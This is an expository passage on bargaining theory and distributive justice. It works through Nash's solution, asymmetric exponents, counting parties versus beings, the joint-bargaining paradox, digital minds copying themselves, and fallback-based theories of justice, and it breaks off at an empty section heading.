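We can also run the calculation backwards, starting from a division and finding the weight that would make it maximise a sum. If A's utility has a multiplier of w, the sum w√x + 2√y is largest when w/(2√x) = 1/√y, so

w = 2√(x/y).

This is A's *implied weight* relative to B's.

| A's units | A's utility | B's utility | A's implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5 | 17.9 | 1 |
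| 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 2 |
| 66.7 | 8.2 | 11.5 | 2.8 |
| 80 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 4 |
| 94.1 | 9.7 | 4.9 | 8 |

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains that the same calculation is possible at every point on the Pareto frontier, and that the frontier's slope at that point determines the weights. Anyone who proposes an efficient division therefore acts as if maximising some weighted sum, whatever their reasons.

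An arbitrator who gives A 80 units acts like a utilitarian who counts A's welfare four times as much as B's. But that arbitrator may believe a point of welfare matters equally in both lives and want nobody to fall behind. An implied weight describes the trade-off at one division, so it isn't evidence that the arbitrator ranks one being above another.

At the Nash solution, each party's implied weight is one over its gain. To see why, call the gains a and b, and consider a tiny transfer that adds da to A's gain and takes db from B's. At the maximum, the transfer leaves the product ab unchanged, so b × da = a × db. Dividing by ab gives

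da/a = db/b.

The losses and gains balance when each is the same percentage of what the party already has. In the 100-unit case, the gains are 7.1 and 14.1, so the implied weights are in the ratio 1/7.1 to 1/14.1, or 2 to 1 in A's favour. If the parties have exponents, each implied weight is the exponent divided by the gain, so A's exponent of 2 gives an implied weight of 2.8.

Multiplying A's utility by its implied weight of 2 gives A 14.1 at the even split, the same as B, so their gains are equal. The even split also maximises the sum of the rescaled utilities. The utilitarian and the egalitarian therefore recommend the same division on this scale, although they disagreed by 60 units on the original one.

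Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, required this coincidence. He accepted an outcome as the value of a game only if some rescaling of the utilities made it both equitable and efficient, in the sense of maximising the total. According to Rachmilevitch, the version published in 1969 showed that Nash's solution is the only scale-invariant rule that meets both aims. Yaari (1981), in *Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley, Nash*, considered the same comparison for theories of distributive justice.

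### Whether the Nash solution is neutral

The scale on which the utilitarian and the egalitarian agree comes from Nash's solution itself, so their agreement does not show that the solution is neutral between them. A's numbers are doubled because that ratio makes the even split look right from both points of view, not because anyone measured A's and B's welfare and found that A's numbers needed doubling.

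On the original scale, which measures welfare, Nash's solution gives a point of A's welfare twice the weight of a point of B's. If B got 100√y instead of 2√y, the product would still be largest at 50 each, and A's implied weight would be 100 times B's. The rule cancels any advantage B has in turning grain into welfare, however large. This protects humans from super-beneficiaries, but someone who accepts Singer's principle could object that it discounts the super-beneficiaries' interests.

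Kaczmarek and colleagues like that Nash's solution tends to favour equal gains. In their example, one option gives two parties gains of 4 each and another gives them 2 and 6. The products are 16 and 12, so the solution selects the equal option. But the solution is also scale-invariant, which limits how far we can read this as a preference for equality. If we multiply the second party's utility by ten, the options become 4 and 40 or 2 and 60, with products of 160 and 120. The solution still selects the first option, although its gains are no longer equal. In both versions, moving to the second option would reduce the first party's gain by 50% and raise the second party's by only 50%, so the product would fall, because 0.5 × 1.5 is less than 1.

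Rachmilevitch notes that the Nash point always lies between the utilitarian and egalitarian points, but even with a common scale, it could be closer to either. He imagines a bargainer who complains that it's unfair to gain so much less than the opponent, and an opponent who replies that conceding would hurt the bargainer only a little and help the opponent a lot. In the 100-unit case, A could make the complaint and B the reply. The Nash point there is exactly halfway in grain, at 50 units, between 20 and 80.

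The Nash solution is a compromise between maximizing the agents' total gain and equalizing their gains, but it isn't always halfway between the two. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* (2015) proves that, in a certain formal sense, it puts more emphasis on the total. A later paper, *The Nash bargaining solution*, uses a measure of closeness under which the side it is closer to varies from problem to problem. Because the answer depends partly on the choice of measure, neither result gives an arbitrator much reason to adopt or reject the rule.

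Nash's solution doesn't depend on the units used to measure each party's utility, which is useful when nobody can compare the parties' welfare. But it can't incorporate the judgement that two beings' welfare matters equally, because the division is the same whether the arbitrator multiplies a hen's utility by 1, by 0.332 or by a millionth.

### How far a small weight goes

A multiplier does affect a weighted sum, but the size of the effect depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose both parties have the same utility curve, and the utility of one more unit to a party with x units is

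x^(−γ),

where γ measures how fast returns diminish. Doubling a party's holding divides the value of its next unit by 2^γ. The next unit is worth 71% as much when γ is 1/2, half as much when γ is 1, and a quarter as much when γ is 2. Linear utility means γ = 0, so every unit is worth the same.

If the parties have weights w₁ and w₂ and receive x₁ and x₂, the weighted sum is largest when the next unit would add the same weighted amount to each:

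w₁ × x₁^(−γ) = w₂ × x₂^(−γ).

Rearranging gives

x₁/x₂ = (w₁/w₂)^(1/γ).

Each party's share is therefore proportional to w^(1/γ), for any number of parties. If one party also gets k times as much welfare from every amount, its share is proportional to (wk)^(1/γ). With equal weights and γ at 1/2, the shares are in the ratio of k² to 1 found earlier.

The table shows how many of 100 units go to the party with the smaller weight when the other party's weight is 1.

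| Returns | Utility curve | Weight 1/2 | Weight 1/100 | Weight 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (γ = 0) | x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| γ = 1/2 | 2√x | 20 | 0.01 | 0.0000000001 |
| γ = 1 | ln x | 33.3 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| γ = 2 | −1/x | 41.4 | 9.1 | 0.1 |

If the units are tonnes of grain, a being with a weight of one millionth gets a tenth of a milligram when γ is 1/2, which is a small fraction of one grain of wheat. It gets 100 grams when γ is 1 and 100 kilograms when γ is 2, although the judgement about how much the being matters is the same in all three cases.

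With linear utility, a party with any weight below 1 gets nothing, because each unit of resources does more weighted good when it goes to a party with a weight of 1. A party gets the same share with a weight of 0.99 as with a weight of one millionth, so even a tiny disagreement about status could decide who gets all the resources. When returns diminish steeply, large disagreements about status change the division much less.

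We can therefore infer little about a weight from the share alone. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise gives humans 0.01% of resources. If everyone had the same curve, maximizing a weighted sum would give humans roughly that share if their weight were one hundredth and γ were 1/2, or if their weight were one hundred-millionth and γ were 2.

The formula also depends on both parties having the same curve. Suppose B instead gains 1 point from every unit, however many it has, while A's utility is ln x with a weight of one millionth. A then gets about a millionth of a unit and B gets the rest, because giving A any more would add less to the weighted total than giving it to B. A's amount stays the same whether the pile contains 100 units or 100 billion. A party made up of digital minds might have nearly linear returns, since it could spend extra resources on more copies. Humans' diminishing returns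 would then protect a fixed amount for them rather than a fixed share of the total.

In Nash's solution, the parties' shares are proportional to their exponents if the fallback is zero and both parties' utilities are the same power of what they receive, such as √x. An exponent of one millionth gives a party about a millionth of the pile, whereas the same weight in the weighted sum would give it about a millionth of a millionth when γ is 1/2.

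### Where exponents come from

Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed unequal exponents in 1972. According to Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, Kalai then found a simpler derivation that uses Nash's axioms without symmetry, the requirement to treat parties alike. Driesen explains that someone might drop this requirement to allow for differences in skill, effort or commitment. But the remaining axioms are compatible with every exponent. As Anbarci and Sun point out, these derivations characterise the whole family of solutions without picking out any one of them, so the exponent has to come from outside the axioms.

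One source is patience. Suppose A and B take turns proposing how to split a dollar, and each round of delay costs A 1% of its value and B 2%. Let a be A's share when A proposes and b be B's share when B proposes. A needs to offer B only what B would get by waiting, so

a = 1 − 0.98b, and similarly b = 1 − 0.99a.

Solving these gives a = 0.02/0.0298, or about 0.67. As the rounds become shorter and the loss from each delay shrinks in proportion, A's share approaches two-thirds, or about 66.7 units in the 100-unit case. Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky proved in 1986 that such negotiations generally approach a Nash solution whose exponents depend on the parties' relative patience.

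An exponent of this kind measures a party's ability to wait. Hunger can lower the exponent, so the party that needs grain most urgently may get less.

Anbarci and Sun also criticise how economists use the 1986 result. Economists who model job search often give firms and workers unequal exponents and cite the result as justification, but they assume for simplicity that everyone discounts the future at the same rate, which would make the exponents equal.

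Exponents can come from other features of the procedure. In some models, a lottery selects who makes each proposal, and a rejection may end the talks. As the risk of breakdown vanishes, each party's exponent approaches its chance of being the proposer. Anbarci and Sun's own game makes the exponent depend on how costly a threat is:

1. A proposes a division.
2. B makes a counterproposal and chooses a probability p that the talks continue. Otherwise both parties get nothing.
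3. If the talks continue, A chooses between the counterproposal and A's original proposal, with all its payoffs multiplied by q.

If q = p, B has to accept a 10% risk of collapse to cut A's original proposal by 10%, and the result is Nash's solution with equal exponents. If q = √p, B has to accept a 19% risk for the same cut, since √0.81 = 0.9, and A's exponent is twice B's.

Anbarci and Sun also give an interpretation that an arbitrator could use without thinking about threats. If a lottery gives A a two-thirds chance of getting the whole pile and B a one-third chance, each has an expected utility of 6.7. Nash's solution with exponents of 2/3 and 1/3 gives them 8.2 and 11.5, so both do better. Anbarci and Sun prove that this solution is the only rule that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and never leaves anyone worse off than the lottery would. With equal exponents, nobody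 does worse than they would with a coin toss for the whole pile. This gives equal exponents a plausible moral basis, as equal chances to decide, though it still doesn't make equal amounts of welfare count equally.

An exponent can also represent confidence in a moral theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider someone who treats each theory they find plausible as a bargaining party and uses the probability they assign to it as its exponent. Splitting a theory with 60% probability into two identical copies with 30% each then doesn't change the proposed division, because g^0.3 × g^0.3 = g^0.6. The number of beings a party represents could serve as an exponent in the same way.

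In one of their examples, two theories assign utilities to three options. One option gives them 1 and 0, another gives 0 and 1, and a compromise gives 0.7 to each. If the fallback is zero for both, the compromise wins whenever each theory's probability is between 30% and 70%, so an exponent of 0.65 gives the same choice as 0.5. An exponent's influence depends on the available options, just as a multiplier's effect depends on γ.

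Kaczmarek and colleagues instead use the probabilities to determine what each side can do without an agreement. In their example, a donor named Jane can't decide between a theory that favours deworming and one that favours soup kitchens. If she is 60% confident in the first, its representative starts with 60% of her money, and the two representatives then bargain with equal exponents. They have nothing to gain from a trade in this case, so Jane splits her donation 60–40.

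### Weights that depend on the outcome

In all these cases, someone chooses the exponents before comparing divisions. Nakamura's 2025 paper describes a class of rules in which the exponents depend on the division. He interprets these rules as the choices of a planner who consults several experts. Each expert expresses each party's gain as a fraction of that party's largest possible gain and computes a weighted product of the fractions, using the weights that give the division the lowest evaluation. An expert can consider some weights less credible than others, which makes those weights less likely to determine the result. The planner adopts the highest evaluation that any expert gives.

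If a single expert allows only equal weights, the planner chooses Nash's solution. If the expert allows all weights equally, the worst evaluation puts all the weight on the party that gets the smallest fraction of its maximum possible gain. The planner therefore maximises that smallest fraction, which gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

Other experts fall between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky. Suppose A's barn again holds only 50 units, and the expert allows A's weight to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. At an even split, A has everything it can use and B has 71% of its largest possible gain. Because B is behind, the expert sets B's weight to 0.6 and A's to 0.4. The best division then gives A 40 units, compared with 50 under Nash and 33.3 under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

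Such weights favour whichever party has the smaller fraction of its own maximum, whatever kind of being it is. All of Nakamura's rules require anonymity between the parties, so an arbitrator who thinks one being has a higher moral status would have to give up anonymity.

Sometimes nobody knows the right exponents. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, note that bargaining power in real negotiations is hard to reduce to a single number. Some of the rules they study use a set of exponents and exclude a division only if another division has a larger weighted product under every exponent in the set. If A's exponent could be anything from 1/2 to 2/3, and the two agents' exponents sum to 1, such a rule keeps every division that gives A between 50 and 66.7 units. It excludes giving A 40 units because giving A 50 produces a larger weighted product under every exponent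 in that range.

They illustrate the idea with two outcomes that an arbitrator can't rank, one equal and the other unequal but with a higher total. If a new option makes everyone better off than the equal outcome does, but has a lower total than the unequal one, it seems reasonable to accept the new option and the unequal outcome and reject the old equal one. The usual consistency condition behind Nash's solution forbids this, because an arbitrator who accepted both old outcomes and still accepts one of them must also accept the other.

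The rule's drawback is that it excludes fewer divisions as the arbitrator becomes more uncertain. If A's exponent could be anything from 0.01 to 0.99, the rule excludes only divisions that give A or B less than one unit.

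## Counting parties or counting beings

A and B have each been a single being so far, so giving the parties equal weight also gave the beings equal weight. Now suppose B negotiates for nine beings who will divide B's share equally, while A negotiates only for itself. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that x units give any being a utility of √x and that everyone gets nothing if the talks fail.

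An arbitrator who counts parties needs a single utility for B, and the obvious choice is the members' total. From y units each member receives y/9, so the total is 9 × √(y/9) = 3√y. Nash's product is then

√x × 3√y,

which is largest when x = y. Each party gets 50 units, so A has 50 and each of the nine has 5.6.

If the arbitrator counts beings, the product has ten factors:

√x × (√(y/9))⁹.

At the maximum, 1/(2x) = 9/(2y), so y = 9x. A gets 10 units and B gets 90, which is 10 for every being.

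When the arbitrator adds utilities instead, the way B reports its utility can implicitly decide whether parties or beings are counted. If B reports its members' total, the sum is √x + 3√y, and B again gets 90 units. If B reports their average, √y/3, the sum is largest when B gets only 10 units for all nine members. Nash's solution with equal exponents gives B 50 units in both cases, because rescaling B's utility doesn't change the solution.

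### Exponents as head counts

The being-counting product is the same as a two-party product in which B's gain has an exponent of 9. More generally, if a and b are the two gains, then

aᵖ × b^q

is the ordinary Nash product for a group of p + q players, of whom p have A's gain and q have B's. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved that this covers every case. The solutions that satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry are precisely those that arise from the symmetric solution by replicating the players. Whole numbers of copies only produce ratios of whole numbers, but these can come as close as we like to any other ratio.

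Replicated players don't have to divide what they receive. If B's units were hours of lamplight that all nine could enjoy at once, each would get a utility of √y instead of √(y/9). The product of utilities would change only by a constant factor, so maximizing it would still give B 90. But the sum would become √x + 9√y, and maximizing it would give B 98.8.

Kalai's result shows that an exponent of 9 is mathematically equivalent to nine players, but not that anyone with an exponent of 9 deserves to be treated as nine. B could be a single being and have that exponent because it loses a ninth as much as A from each delay.

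### The joint-bargaining paradox

Three people can share 90 units if they all agree, and each person's utility equals the number of units they get. Nash's solution gives them 30 each. Two of them then merge into one party and agree to split its share equally. Nash's solution now gives each party 45 units, so the two partners get 22.5 each and the third person gets 45.

John Harsanyi pointed out this *joint-bargaining paradox* in 1977. It is surprising because people often form unions to strengthen their position. For each partner to get z units, the party has to win 2z, which leaves 90 − 2z for the outsider. The product z(90 − 2z) is largest at z = 22.5. Giving each partner one more unit takes two units from the outsider, so a rule that treats the outsider and one representative partner symmetrically gives the partner less.

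By merging, the partners also lose what the literature calls a "right to talk". *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2007) describes a lottery for choosing the proposer. It first picks one of the parties, each with the same chance, and then one of that party's members. Before the merger, each person has a one-third chance of proposing. Afterwards, each partner has a one-quarter chance and the outsider has a one-half chance. As the risk of breakdown after a refusal approaches zero, the expected shares approach 22.5 for each partner and 45 for the outsider.

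In *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, Chae and Heidhues propose a solution that keeps the paradox. They treat the merged party as an "institutional player" with preferences built from its members' preferences. Their formula raises each being's gain to the power 1/c, where c is the number of beings in its party. The three exponents in the example are therefore 1/2, 1/2 and 1.

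Their solution keeps Pareto optimality, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires symmetry when everyone bargains alone, and adds an axiom about representation. If a party's members are in identical positions, each must get what they would get if one of them bargained for all. The calculation with z applies this axiom. Nash's solution for three separate people violates it because it still gives each partner 30 after the merger.

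Bergantiños and colleagues show that other axioms can replace this one, including a requirement that parties splitting a fixed sum all get the same total. That requirement may be reasonable for two companies, but when one party is a single person and the other is nine hungry people, it assumes without argument that we should count parties rather than people.

Chae and Moulin (2010), in *Bargaining among groups*, derive a more flexible family of solutions from a consistency axiom and several invariance and monotonicity properties. Each solution has a constant α ≥ 0 such that a group with c members has bargaining power proportional to c^α. Using this power as the group's exponent gives the following results in the two examples.

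| α | Each partner's share of 90 | Outsider's share of 90 | Nine beings' share of 100 | Lone being's share of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| 1/2 | 26.4 | 37.3 | 75 | 25 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 36 | 18 | 98.8 | 1.2 |

An arbitrator can count parties by setting α to 0, or beings by setting it to 1. Between 0 and 1, the paradox persists in a weaker form. Above 1, people who merge gain at the outsider's expense. Only α = 1 makes it irrelevant whether the partners merge. Chae and Moulin's axioms allow all these values, so an arbitrator who chooses 1 needs a further reason, such as the equal worth of the three people.

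Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, fixes the procedure instead. Each group first agrees on a proposal, and a lottery then picks one, with chances proportional to group size. The two partners together have a two-thirds chance, so nobody loses a right to talk by merging, and each person gets 30 again.

Merging can benefit the members even when the procedure counts parties, if some of them can achieve something without the rest. Vidal-Puga discusses an example from Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis in which two small traders can earn 1 each alone, a large trader can earn 2.69 alone, and all three can earn 5.19 together. If the small traders can earn 2.5 as a pair, merging raises each one's share from 1.22 to 1.25. If they can earn only 2 as a pair, merging lowers each one's share from 1.135 to 1.125. In this second case, Vidal-Puga's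 size-weighted procedure would instead raise each merged trader's share to 1.167. In the published version of the paper, Vidal-Puga (2012) reports that the procedure removes the paradox of members losing by merging in all *convex* games, where a member adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one.

### Leaving the party

If merging makes people worse off, they may want to split up. In *Bargaining and membership*, Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga study a model in which members can leave a group and bargain alone, under a rule that counts each group once.

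In the 100-unit case, B's nine members start with 5.6 units each. When one leaves, there are three parties with 33.3 units each, so the leaver gains 27.7 and the other eight drop to 4.2. The next member also gains by leaving, and so on until there are ten parties with 10 units each, the same division as counting beings from the start. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga prove that members who move one at a time, each for their own immediate benefit, always reach an arrangement that no single member wants to change.

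This depends on members being able to leave their group. Vidal-Puga considers the party-counting rule a good measure of what people can expect when they don't control their membership, as with the member states of a federation. That may be right as a prediction, but when an arbitrator uses the rule, it does the most lasting harm in these same cases. Nine hens with one spokesman are stuck with a small share because they can't register as nine parties, as freer beings could.

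### Gaining weight by making copies

An arbitrator who counts beings has the opposite problem, because a party can gain weight by creating more of them. Suppose B is a single digital mind that is easy to copy and starts with 50 units. If each copy adds a weight of 1, B's party of n minds gets 100n/(n + 1) units. One copy raises the party's share to 66.7 units, eight copies raise it to 90, and 98 copies raise it to 99, which reduces A's share from 50 units to 1 even though A has done nothing.

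When there are nine Bs, the original B's own share also falls from 50 to 10. A mind that only wants resources for itself therefore has no reason to make copies, but one that wants to build a cathedral does, because its copies presumably want the same cathedral and the nine can pool 90 units for it. A could respond by making eight copies of its own. Each party would then have 50 units again, but each being would have 5.6 instead of 50.

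A group can raise its share by adding members who contribute nothing. In Vidal-Puga's example, two people can earn a sum only by working together, so each expects half. A third person, who adds nothing to any group, then joins the second. Under his size-weighted formula, the first person's share falls to 33.3%, the second's rises to 58.3% and the third gets 8.3%. The older rule, which counts each group once, satisfies an axiom under which moving such members between groups never affects anyone else. Vidal-Puga rejects the axiom, arguing that a person who contributes nothing may still have bargaining power. This is plausible if that person can veto the agreement, but it also lets a group gain by recruiting idle members.

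Counting parties doesn't prevent manipulation either. B could register two shell companies, give each a seat, and raise its share from 50 to 75 without creating any new beings. An arbitrator can refuse to recognise a shell company without wronging it, but refusing to recognise a copy is much harder to justify if the copy is conscious and needs what it is asking for.

### What a copy should count for

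The arbitrator could set permanent weights by counting everyone on a certain date. If B was alone on that date, B's party gets 50 units however many copies it makes later. The date has to be in the past, since announcing one in advance would give everyone a reason to make copies before it.

A copy made after the date has no weight of its own and depends on whatever its party gives it, as does any child born to A after the date. Copies can be made much faster than humans can have children, which is a good reason to worry about the speed of copying but doesn't affect how much a copy's hunger matters. The weights would also become less accurate as members died and new ones replaced them.

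Copies could instead share the original's weight, so that each of the nine has an exponent of 1/9. Their nine factors then multiply to the same term that B had alone, and the party still gets 50 units. This is Chae and Heidhues's formula, with everyone descended from the same original treated as one party. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's exponents treat identical copies of a moral theory in the same way, which is clearly desirable there because a theory has no needs that a smaller share could leave unmet.

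Dividing one party's weight among its copies conflicts with the equal worth of beings. Suppose A and one of B's copies are in equal pain and there is one dose of painkiller. A lottery weighted by their exponents would give the copy one chance in ten. The original B would have the same odds, even if somebody had copied it without its consent. An enemy could weaken B's claim by copying B again.

Sharing weight also has a different effect in a sum of utilities. If each of the nine has a utility multiplier of 1/9 and everyone has the square-root curve, the party gets 10 units, so it loses 40 by making copies. With logarithmic utility it gets 50, the same as without copies. If returns diminish faster, with γ = 2, it gets 75 and again gains from copying. An arbitrator who wants to remove the incentive to copy by sharing weights therefore has to know the shape of the utility curve, unless the weights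 are exponents in Nash's product.

A third possibility is to weight beings by how distinct they are. For instance, if s measures the similarity between members, from 0 for unrelated minds to 1 for identical ones, n members could have a combined exponent of

n / (1 + (n − 1)s).

Nine identical minds would count as one, and nine unrelated minds would count as nine. At s = 0.5, nine minds would count as 1.8, and their party would get 64.3 units, or 7.1 for each member.

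Giving similar agents less weight makes sense for evidence, since nine witnesses who all read the same newspaper tell a court little more than one of them would. It makes much less sense for welfare, because a person's toothache hurts no less when a similar person has one too. The rule would also count a flock of closely related hens for less than a mixed flock of the same size, although the cages hurt both flocks equally. And B could easily get around the rule by giving each copy different hobbies.

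Someone might defend a narrower version, in which two minds with exactly the same experiences count as one because there is only one experience. On this view, a perfect duplicate adds no welfare and deserves no extra weight. But the two would count separately as soon as their experiences diverged. If the arbitrator fed one and not the other, for example, the hungry one would have its own claim.

If every full being has a weight of 1, more beings will always mean more weight, so it seems better to limit copying than to discount the copies. A rule could require B to set aside enough of its own 50 units to support each copy before making it. At 10 units per being, B could then make four copies without taking anything from A. This rule would be hard to enforce. If B makes eight copies anyway, the arbitrator can hold B responsible, but the copies didn't choose to exist. Leaving them with 5.6 units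 each to deter B would punish them for what B did, while giving them 10 units each would mean taking 40 from A, who had no say in the copying.

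## Power and fallback positions

In the examples so far, nobody got anything if the talks failed. Suppose instead that A could get 40 of the 100 units without B's agreement, while B would still get nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, each party's utility is now the number of units it gets.

Nash's solution counts only gains over the fallback, so the arbitrator maximises (x − 40) × y. The parties have 60 units to gain from agreeing, and the product is largest when each gains 30, so A gets 70 units and B gets 30. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions give the same division here.

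An arbitrator who wants B to have more can raise B's exponent. If the exponents are p for A and q for B, B gets q/(p + q) of the 60 units of gains. If B's exponent is twice A's, A ends up with 60 units in total and B with 40. Equal shares require B to get five-sixths of the gains, so B's exponent must be five times A's. In general, if A's fallback is d, equal shares require B's exponent to be 50/(50 − d) times A's.

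| A's fallback | A's and B's units with equal weights | Weight B needs for equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 and 50 | 1 |
| 20 | 60 and 40 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 70 and 30 | 5 |
| 49 | 74.5 and 25.5 | 50 |
| 50 | 75 and 25 | No weight is large enough |

An arbitrator who thinks A and B matter equally, and so gives them equal exponents in Nash's solution, still proposes 70 units for A and 30 for B, only because A can do better alone. But an arbitrator doesn't have to use Nash's solution. A would accept equal shares if the only alternative were no deal, because A prefers 50 units to the 40 it would get alone.

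### Leaving and waiting

A's 40 units could come from a neighbour who will provide them if A abandons the talks for good, or from a field that feeds A for as long as the talks continue. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, calls what the parties get after breaking off the talks the *exit point* and what they get while still negotiating the *impasse point*.

In Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, only the impasse point, which is what each party gets while the talks continue, enters Nash's product as the fallback. The exit point, which is what a party gets by leaving, sets the minimum that party will accept. If A and B are both hungry during the talks, A gets 50 units with or without the neighbour's offer of 40, because B knows that A won't leave 50 to take 40. If the neighbour offered 60, A would get exactly 60. The field is worth more to A than the neighbour's offer because A can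 wait while B goes hungry, and A gets 70.

In a wage dispute, the impasse point is the income workers and the firm have during a strike, and the exit point is what they would get if the workers found other jobs. Binmore notes that labour economists have traditionally used the exit point as the fallback. He thinks there is little justification for this unless the parties can bind themselves in advance to walk out.

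### Justice as mutual advantage

Some philosophers think justice consists of the terms that self-interested parties would accept because each does better with an agreement than without one. On this view, an arbitrator shouldn't try to cancel out the parties' fallback positions, because these determine how much each party gains from cooperating.

The best-known theory of this kind is by Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*. The parties begin from an initial bargaining position, make claims, and then offer concessions until they agree. As Binmore describes the procedure, each party claims the most it could have without pushing the other below the initial position. In the example, A claims 100 units and B claims 60. A party's relative concession is

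(claim − outcome) / (claim − initial position),

and Gauthier's rule makes the larger of the two concessions as small as possible. At 70 and 30, A has conceded 30 of a possible 60 units, and so has B. Any other way of dividing all 100 units would require one of them to concede more than half. With two parties, the rule is equivalent to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

Gauthier excludes from the starting point any advantage that a party gained by making others worse off. If A took 30 of those 40 units from B by force, a fair starting point would be 10 for A and 30 for B. Each party still gains 30 units from the agreement, so A ends up with 40 and B with 60. This correction moves 30 units from A to B, as much as raising B's weight from 1 to infinity would.

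Binmore agrees that a theory of justice needs a starting point but finds Gauthier's criteria for choosing it ad hoc. He thinks the starting point should follow from the parties' situation, so a theorist can't select it. He also rejects Gauthier's argument for the concession rule, which is that each party wants to concede as little as possible, so nobody can expect another rational person to make a concession that they wouldn't make themselves. Binmore points out that "concession" first means a fraction in a formula and then something more complex. Two parties who give up the same fraction may give up very different things, so equal rationality doesn't obviously require equal fractions.

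Gauthier and Binmore disagree most deeply about keeping agreements. Gauthier thinks that rational people can constrain themselves to keep a bargain, whereas Binmore thinks they will keep it only if doing so is in their interest at every stage. In one of Binmore's examples, two criminals want to exchange heroin for money, and either could walk away with whatever they are holding. They have to exchange small amounts, at a rate that never gives either of them a reason to stop and renegotiate. A social contract has no outside enforcer either, so Binmore would allow only self-enforcing agreements.

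In Binmore's theory, two people bargain behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, each with an equal chance of ending up in either role. He believes that purely self-interested people who start from the actual status quo could reach egalitarian conclusions this way.

He uses Nash's solution only to predict what rational individuals would agree to under certain ideal conditions, so whether anyone likes the result is as irrelevant as whether anyone likes 2 + 2 = 4. He doesn't claim that the solution is itself fair, since it can't be used to compare utility between people.

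Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* instead derives Nash's solution from scale invariance and the Suppes-Sen principle, a weak and widely accepted criterion of distributive justice. The principle rules out an outcome if the parties could reach another that is better for both of them than that outcome, or better for both than the same outcome with their utilities swapped.

To illustrate the combination, suppose both fallbacks are zero and someone proposes 80 units for A and 20 for B. If each of B's units counts as 2 points, the utilities are 80 for A and 40 for B. Swapping these utilities would take only 40 units each. The parties could then share the remaining 20 units and both do better than in the swap, so the principle rejects the proposal. It never rejects an even split, whatever scale is used for B's utility. If each of B's units counts as k points, swapping the utilities takes 50k + 50/k units,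 which is never less than the 100 available.

This argument supports treating the parties impartially, but it doesn't compare their welfare, since the arbitrator can choose k freely. It also applies only to gains over the fallback, so it can't correct an unfair fallback.

### Beings with nothing to withhold

If A could get all 100 units without B's agreement, B would get nothing under any of these rules, whatever B's weight. Many animals are in B's position, and humans would be too if a powerful AI didn't need to bargain with them. For example, a hen can't withhold her eggs, so the farmer's fallback already includes them, and the farmer gains nothing more by reaching an agreement with her.

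In *Theories of Justice* (1989), Brian Barry objected that justice as mutual advantage fails to protect people who are too weak to bargain. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argued that social contract theories based on mutual advantage deal badly with people with severe disabilities, people in poor countries and nonhuman animals. Gauthier accepted much of this as a consequence of his theory, holding that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

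Defenders of mutual advantage can reply that their theory covers only part of morality, so cruelty to a hen might be wrong without being unjust. This reply makes the theory easier to believe, but it doesn't help an arbitrator decide how much grain the hen should get.

They can also point out that stronger parties often care about weaker ones. Parents bargain for their children, and a party's utility can include the welfare of its dog, though this doesn't protect strays. Even self-interested people have a reason to support care for the disabled, because anyone could be disabled by an accident. This reason doesn't extend to animals, because no person could become one.

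A veil of ignorance could supply the missing reason by making the parties imagine that they might be the hen. But whoever designs the veil must decide which beings' roles to include, and a theory of mutual advantage gives no reason to include a being that can't bargain. Binmore also requires agreements to be self-enforcing, but once the farmer learns that they are the farmer, they have no selfish reason to keep a promise to the hens.

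The objection is weaker against Binmore, who uses Nash's solution to predict what people will get, because a prediction that the weak will get very little may well be true. But even an accurate prediction doesn't settle what the weak are owed, which is what Barry and Nussbaum were asking.

### The names of goods

In 1986, John Roemer argued that bargaining theory discards information needed to determine what is just. He concluded that principles of justice must take into account the "names" of goods, meaning which goods people are dividing, and not only how much utility the goods produce. In a reply, *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare* (1986), Scanlon generally agrees with Roemer's criticism of bargaining theory.

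The standard bargaining rules treat a division of insulin like a division of champagne if the feasible utilities and fallbacks match. They also represent fallbacks only as numbers, so A's 40 units count the same whether A grew them or stole them. Gauthier has to add the history of the fallback because the bargaining problem doesn't include it.

Roemer also tried to prove that anyone who wants to equalise resources must equalise welfare. In his story of Andrea and Bob, Bob gets less utility from eating corn because their endorphins differ. If endorphins count as a hidden resource, equalising resources means compensating Bob. Roemer generalised this with an axiom that requires consistent treatment of two divisions whenever their effects on utility match.

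Scanlon accepts that the story has some intuitive force but argues that the axiom applies much more broadly, even when the goods are different and nothing is hidden. The most natural reason to accept such an axiom is the belief that only utility matters, which an advocate of equal resources rejects.

Scanlon's example is religion. A fair society can give everyone the freedom to practise their faith and protect them against discrimination. Equalising welfare would also mean compensating people whose religion makes them feel guilty, which Scanlon finds odd because believers don't regard their convictions as bad luck. He would measure shares by general interests that people have in common, such as food, shelter and education. He admits that this list isn't simply given, so somebody has to argue for each item. An arbitrator who included hens would need to argue for a different list, perhaps with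 space to move and freedom from injury.

Binmore defends using only utilities to predict the outcome of bargaining. He considers a trading game in which each party can announce only a maximum quantity and a minimum price, and the outcome therefore depends on the physical goods as well as on utilities. Parties who were free to negotiate as they liked wouldn't accept these restrictions, so he concludes that information other than utilities is irrelevant when there are no unexplained restrictions. His argument supports leaving the names of goods out of a prediction, but it doesn't give an arbitrator a reason to ignore the difference between insulin and champagne.

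### The slug and the galaxy

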